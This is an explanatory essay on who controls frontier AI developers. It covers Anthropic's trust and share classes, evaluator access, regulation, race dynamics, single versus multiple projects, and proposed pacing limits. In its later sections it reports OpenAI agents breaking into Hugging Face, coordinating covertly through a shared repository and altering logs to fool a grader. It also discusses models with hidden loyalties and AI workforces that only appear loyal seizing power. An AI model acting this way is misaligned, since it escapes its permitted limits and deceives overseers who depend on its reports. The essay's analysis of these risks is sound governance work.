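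Before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elected four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected one, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders could nevertheless change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as the trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

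The listing left the trust in charge of most board seats and gave the founders a majority of the other votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
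| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% comes from a single Class F share, and issuing new shares does not reduce it. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Judging by the size of other holdings in Anthropic, the seven founders' Class A shares add up to about a tenth of the company. Any four founders can decide how the Class F share votes (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A.

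The founders' privilege begins to lapse once the number of founders remaining has been below three for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the company buys the share back for nothing after another 450 days. After that, the trust keeps its power to choose most directors.

The trustees, who do not run the company, include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the leaders of a global health organisation and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is good at ordinary corporate governance but not equipped to oversee AI safety. To remove the chief executive, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed to do it, or replace them with people who would. They would also need to find out that something was wrong, which is hard for part-time outsiders if management does not tell them.

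Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees get their votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the listing has moved the power to overrule the trustees from outside investors to Anthropic's founders and employees. This protects the company from investors who want quicker profits, but gives the trustees less protection against the people they oversee.

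Large partners without votes still have influence. For example, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no independent board. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's filings show that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have held just over half of all shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

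Page and Brin can therefore replace every director if they agree, whereas Anthropic's founders can elect only a minority of their company's board. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google also has no outside cloud provider with the kind of power over it that Microsoft had over OpenAI.

### What a developer knows about its customers

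Boards and founders decide which uses of a model to permit, but they may never learn what a customer did with it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed that strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

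Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Anthropic supplied the model, another company built the targeting system, and the military used it in secret operations. A developer can cut off a customer for breaking its rules only if it knows they were broken.

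A government can also punish a company that refuses its demands. In early 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The courts protected the company in this case, but only after about half a year.

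### How a small group could use AI to take power

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize a country. They think that the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials would be the most likely to try, and that established democracies are also at risk. They consider AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking.

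Even dictators rely on other people, who can refuse to help. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed only the dictator, far fewer people could refuse.

Suppose a plot needs the help of 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If obedient AI replaces 490 of them, the chance that none of the remaining ten objects is about 90%, even though each is no more loyal than before. The numbers are invented, and real people influence one another, but the example shows how much protection large organisations get from needing so many people.

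A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice, because a model could serve all its users well while secretly favouring one person, perhaps an insider with access to its training. If that model later helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Governments and armies could then depend on AI systems without knowing whom those systems would obey in a crisis.

A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves. The leading companies' unreleased models are probably only a few months ahead of the ones they sell. But if AI research sped up greatly, a lead of a few months could give insiders far better advice on strategy and persuasion than anyone else had. A head of state could get similar access by taking charge of a national project, at first with full legal authority.

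### Safeguards against such a group

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest models with several outside parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

Developers can build some of these rules into the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution under which the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In effect, Anthropic is asking Claude to behave like the troops in Moscow. But whoever controls the training can remove this refusal, so the rule protects the public from Anthropic's leaders only if others in the company would notice the change and could stop it.

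The other safeguards have weaknesses too. Testing might miss a hidden loyalty that appears only in rare situations the testers did not think of. Sharing the strongest models reduces exclusive access but gives more people the chance to misuse them, which is why Anthropic vets organisations before they can use Mythos. Stronger government oversight makes it harder for a company's chief executive to misuse a system, but may make it easier for a head of state to do so. Buying from several suppliers seems the most practical of the proposals in 2026, since three companies offer models of similar strength, but it would give little protection if one of them secretly had a much better model.

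### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can remove a few kinds of information from them, including customer data, legal advice and details of how a model is built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.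 But SecureBio, which tests for biological risks under a more limited arrangement, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

Removals can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's investigation of research speed at Anthropic, which began before the company announced these terms. Six people also cannot read everything that 5,300 employees and their agents produce. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the inspectors who work inside large banks, because banks have bigger teams of examiners and decades of established procedure.

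OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In November OpenAI signed up four organisations on different terms. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

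Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when a refusal has limited its conclusions. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

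Assessors at either company can warn the public, but the announced terms do not give them the power to stop a training run or a release. They are also more likely to catch a model that disobeys the company than a senior insider who misuses an obedient model, because that insider may have a say in what the assessors see.

### What governments can require

The companies accepted outside assessment voluntarily, although OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised it in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed as well. Some recent laws go further:

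| Jurisdiction | Main powers or duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers | August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
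| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

Maximum fines differ enormously between the European Union and New York. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. At OpenAI's recent annualized revenue of about $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). OpenAI takes in that amount about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate.

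These laws mostly require developers to tell outsiders about risks and incidents. They don't specify who inside a company may give a powerful model its instructions, and they may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the European law's research exemption covers such testing.

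In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it wouldn't show an assessor, but lawsuits usually take years.

The American government has also tried to treat models as controlled exports. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to many foreign countries. It covered models trained with more than about 10^26 operations, a fifth of the number later used to train Grok 4. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Such a rule can keep weights out of foreign data centres, but it does not limit how a company or its government uses them at home.

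### When the weights are public

Most of these controls work only while a company has the only copy of the weights. Once it has published them, no board, trust or court can get every copy back. A court can order the developer to take down the files, and it can punish people who misuse the model, but only if it can find them. The developer no longer knows who is using the model, and a cloud provider that refuses to run it can stop only its own customers from using it there.

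The developer still has the staff, training data, unpublished methods and compute it needs to build a successor. If it keeps that successor private, users of the old model must keep using it, find another supplier or pay for access to the new one. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models for years but did not release those of Muse Spark, which came out in 2026. Anyone can still run Llama, but that gives them no control over Muse Spark.

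Open weights also do not make everyone equally powerful, since running many copies still takes a lot of compute. For Davidson and colleagues' purposes, releasing a model ends exclusive access to its abilities, but it also lets users remove its refusals. A theft may instead keep access exclusive, because the thief gains a powerful system in secret, the public gets nothing, and the owner may not know that anyone else has it.

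### When nobody controls the system

People who hold the weights and the off switch may still fail to control what the system does. OpenAI employees had the authority to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the agents had already broken in before anyone could stop them. The outside investigation that followed had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement their own report described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said they lacked good ways to understand what AI systems are doing when many agents work together.

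An attempted coup could make it more likely that people lose control of AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power must trust it with a great deal and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI workforce that makes the coup possible only appears loyal and has aims of its own, it may keep the power for itself.

People could also lose control gradually while keeping all their formal powers. Anthropic's trustees could still appoint directors, and the directors could still dismiss the chief executive, but all of them might depend on reports that AI had written about other AI. They could overrule the AI's advice only if they understood enough to know when it was wrong. In a network of agents with many owners, like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe, nobody could shut down the whole network alone, because each owner could switch off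 only its own agents.

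## One project or several: racing, security and the spread of power

Rival developers can check one another in ways that a board or a trust cannot. A competitor understands the technology, has good reason to expose a dangerous product, and can offer customers an alternative. But rivals also make each other hurry, because a company that stops for three months to test its model may lose its lead. People who want a single AGI project, for the West or for the whole world, hope to remove that pressure, while those who want several worry more about what a single project could do with its power.

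### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled how much safety rival teams would give up to win. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

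A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in AI, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so it expects to gain εse/µ. It also expects to lose ε/n, because it has a 1/n chance of winning with an AI that is now slightly more dangerous. The teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, nobody cuts safety.

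With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half and five teams on one fifth. The table gives the risk of disaster for these cases and for others with µ = 1, using the formulas in the paper:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
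| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous in every column. Knowledge does too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives up safety to stay in the race. However, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is seldom weak.

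In this model, a project with no rivals would have no reason to cut safety, but a merger may change how hostile the remaining teams are. Three companies with an enmity of 0.5 run a 33% risk if nobody knows anyone's capability. If two governments turned them into two national projects with an enmity of 1, the risk would rise to 50%, despite there being one fewer team.

The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which exaggerates the prize. A company that released the best model of 2026 a few weeks before its rivals gained much less, so it had less reason to gamble. But the model leaves out the AIs of the teams that lose. The second and third companies finish their systems too, and each system may fail. If three companies each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is 14%.

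### Merging the Western projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western countries put all their AGI development into one project. A single project would reduce racing between companies, though teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down without a merger. Competition also helps safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

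Dario Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on such effects, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to set this example, and that its racing encourages others to race too.

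The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool compute and increase the American lead, which would let it slow down later, when safety work matters most. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 2.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Research with that much compute would be about 1.5 times as fast as OpenAI's, by Greenblatt's formula and ignoring the extra researchers. If China started seven months behind and kept its old pace, it would be about 13 months behind after a year. If China pooled its own compute and sped up by the same factor, the American lead would shrink to less than five months.

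Forethought thinks China might well respond by centralising, or might try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large project would also be more bureaucratic and might have fewer new ideas. If these problems slowed its work by a third, they would cancel the gain from pooling compute. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

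A merger would leave fewer places to steal weights from, and the government could give the project its best protection. But thieves would try harder, and perhaps earlier, to steal from the only Western project, and a very large project has many employees and buildings to protect. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal, but that China would be among the thieves least likely to give up because it has great skill and a strong motive. So the merger would do more to keep AGI away from criminals and smaller states than from China.

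Separate companies could also have strong security if the government provided or required it. Anthropic's plans suggest that companies do not have enough security yet. The company postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic.

Forethought worries most that a merged project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice if it misbehaved. No rival would force it to sell its best system, so the rest of the world would probably get weaker AI, later and at a higher price. It would also work more closely with the American government, because a president could give one project much more attention than each of several. All this would make it easier to build secret loyalties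 into a model and carry out an AI-enabled coup.

Rules could limit this power, for example by requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models and to stay out of lobbying and the media. Forethought considers such rules weaker than competition. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly can drop a rule once it is powerful enough to ignore the people who made it.

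Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It stresses that it is very unsure, but says nobody should be very confident that a single project would be good. Centralising could look better if several companies prove impossible to secure, if regulation fails to calm the race between them, or if China has too few chips to respond. The researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher could accept more concentration of power in return for a slower race.

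Forethought disputes the view that the high cost of frontier models makes a merger inevitable. It argues that two projects can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, since each could then cover its costs with half the revenue. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, it suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one.

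It also describes arrangements between the two extremes. A central project could do only the pre-training and safety tests, then give private companies access to models almost as good as its best, which they would adapt and sell. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable model. Forethought thinks the design matters more than the number of projects, so a single project could be better or worse than several competing companies, depending on how well each arrangement is regulated and held accountable.

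### LeCun's good AIs against rogue ones

LeCun thinks having many AI systems would also protect people from AI. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that if one system went rogue, good ones could act as police against it. He said, for example, that an AI trying to manipulate people would first have to get past their own AI assistants, which would treat it much as a spam filter treats junk mail.

This already works where the defender sees the attack coming and can block it easily, as with spam. It works less well where attack is easier than defence. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and a defender's AI has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. An equally capable attacker's AI, searching independently, has a 99% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, and it may need only one. Defence is even harder in biology. Someone could release a new virus in a day, while people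 would need months to make and distribute a vaccine, even if a friendly AI designed it within hours.

Shared flaws can help or hurt the defender. If both AIs in the example have the same strengths and gaps, the attacker's AI finds only flaws that the defender has already fixed. But similar AIs are less reliable when they are used to check another system's behaviour. If three AIs each miss one dangerous act in ten, all three miss the same act only once in 1,000 times if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they have the same blind spot. The leading models have learned from much of the same text by similar methods, so they probably share some blind spots.

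AI systems may also cooperate against people instead of stopping one another. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. During a hacking test, the agents began to communicate through a software repository they could all reach, and they worked together on the break-in because they expected to find answers at Hugging Face. They then altered the records of their actions to fool the automated grader. The incident shows that having many AIs does not by itself protect people, but it is weak evidence of how rivals' AIs would treat each other, because all these agents came from one company.

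LeCun's police also have to be roughly as capable as the AI they are chasing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now have models of similar strength, which supports his argument. But a rogue system would probably be one of the newest, still inside a company, while most defenders would have models several months older. If AI research suddenly accelerated at one company, a gap of a few months might be too large for the defenders to close. The defenders would also need permission to act, and an AI that can shut down other people's computers to stop an attack could do serious damage if it made a mistake or changed sides.

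### A national project or an international one

Supporters of a national project think the country that leads in superintelligence will have power over all others. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable to that of nuclear weapons, so democracies had to get it first. He doubted that start-ups could protect their weights from foreign spies, and preferred an elected government's chain of command to a chief executive's judgement. He also argued that a secure lead over China would leave time for safety work.

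The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. President Trump has left the work to companies, but he also thinks the race is about who gets there first. In September 2026 he said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

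Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind such a race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Good security would make an attack more likely, because rivals that cannot keep up by stealing the weights may prefer to strike.

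A system would have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of every army and every other AI. That would also make losing control more likely, because there would be little time to work out how to control it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over other countries. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could end it in the United States.

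A government can take these risks into account and still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will choose to build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if nobody could verify it perfectly.

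They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with numbers. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each prefers to hold back if the other will. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, a country can expect 10p points from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is greater than 1/9.

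The argument depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2 points. A president who believed his country could finish in secret, keep control and dominate the world might value it at 12. Racing would then be worth 1 + 11p, which is more than 10p however trustworthy the other side is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off holding back. Katzke and Futerman therefore need to persuade governments that a lone winner would gain little, and Trump's remark suggests he disagrees.

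They are also optimistic about verification, expecting work on superintelligence to require huge, visible data centres and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In 2026, however, the strongest systems are commercial products, and companies train them on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which model its chips are training.

An international project could remove both the rival and the enmity. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium whose member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere outside it. Project Tapestry pools chips across borders but has no power to stop anyone else from building AGI. A consortium with that power would need inspections and penalties, and its members would have to agree on who could give the system orders. Outsiders could not limit its power by building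 a rival, so it would concentrate power even more than a national project unless its members could effectively block one another.

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a similar suggestion, calling for an international body that could inspect systems and require audits. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either in a government-led project or through a collective limit on how fast capabilities grow, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian report. They did not want to stop development altogether, and argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping it would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail. In 2026, Altman and Pachocki again called for an international body able to slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything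 is not the future we want*.

### Access, profits and a say

Having several companies does not guarantee that power is widely spread. The developers of the three strongest public models are all American, so one government can regulate, threaten or take over all of them. Roughly two dozen founders, directors and trustees hold most of the votes that matter at these companies. Competition limits what any one company can do, but hardly anyone outside the United States has a formal say in what these companies build.

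A customer in Kenya can switch to Google if Anthropic raises its prices. This is a real benefit of competition, and a single project might not offer it. But if Washington ordered all three companies to stop serving Kenya, the customer would be left with open-weight models. Access to a model, a share of the profits and a say in decisions are therefore different things, and a person can have one without the others:

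| Who | Access | Profits | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customer of Anthropic | Yes, within the company's rules | No | No |
| Public shareholder in Anthropic | Only as a customer | Yes | A vote on general matters, but not on most board seats |
| Trustee of Anthropic | Only as a customer | No | Helps elect most directors |
| User of a downloaded open-weight model | Yes, and the developer cannot take it back | None of the developer's | Only over that copy |

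In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggests that one or more companies should develop AGI while people and institutions worldwide own shares in them. Governments would set rules for responsible development and promise not to seize the shares, and the companies would strengthen their internal governance. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect, but he argues that it would include more of the world than a national Manhattan Project. It would also be quicker to set up than a new international laboratory, he argues, because stock markets and company law already exist. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to want it to fail.

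Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is a partial test of whether offering shares widely spreads ownership. The company sold about one share for every eight people in the world. But at $83 each, the shares were too expensive for most people, while investors who already had money could buy as many as they were allotted. A wide offer does not lead to equal ownership unless someone gives shares to people who cannot afford them, or governments tax the profits and distribute the proceeds.

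Even if ownership were equal, whoever appoints the directors would control most decisions. Anthropic's public shareholders may grow rich without being able to stop a training run. Foreign shareholders also depend on the American government, which might take control of the company in an emergency or block payments abroad. Bostrom's plan needs a believable promise that the government will do neither, and such a promise is least believable when AGI looks most valuable. People without shares would also bear the risks of a disaster, but they would have a say only through their governments.

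### Can rivals agree on a limit?

If a few companies could agree to slow down, they might avoid the worst effects of the race without merging. Amodei called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, but Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

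The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process, and all six agreed to meet regularly to set standards. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors.

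In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that developers agree on "common limits" that none of them would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Next Web reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

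Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token after pre-training. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln q over a large text, where q is the probability the model gives the correct token, so lower is better. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric average) therefore rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%. He argues that new abilities mostly come from better pre-training, and that this measure will stay useful after today's tests become too easy.

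Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that loss could serve as the limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

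| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A cap that covered only pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want. He prefers to combine tests on finished models, checks of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and resident outside auditors. He also wants companies to wait before using a new model to build its successor.

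The two companies agree on more than this suggests. Pachocki had already admitted that reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. The cap might still be useful even though it misses these gains. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still gained ability about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially once companies focus entirely on methods the cap doesn't restrict.

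Comparing companies will be difficult, because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code. A common measure requires a shared text that no developer has trained on. Publishing the curves also gives rivals a clearer view of who is ahead, as Pachocki acknowledged. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge can make a race more dangerous, but they also warned that secrecy can prevent the trust needed for an agreement.

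Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It is postponing its next pre-training run, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can see when the training starts, and that Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research. The assessors now working inside Anthropic could check some of this, if the company lets them see enough and publish what they find.

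Trust also gets harder with each extra participant. If a company is 90% sure that each rival will keep an agreement, and the rivals act independently, it can be 81% sure that two will both keep it, but only 59% sure that five will. A small group can therefore coordinate more easily, but it also looks more like a cartel. The American Conservative argues that pacing rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers that cannot afford to comply. Competition law normally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies have requested an exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a "ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. If a public body set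 the limit, people outside the companies would have a say, and the companies would not need to make a private deal.

By 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged data and proposals but had not announced a common limit, a figure for it or a way to enforce it. They might not need China's agreement to start. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American companies held back finished models for another six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap between the two countries might hardly change. Limits on compute or automated research would reduce the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk thinks the country would probably stay ahead.
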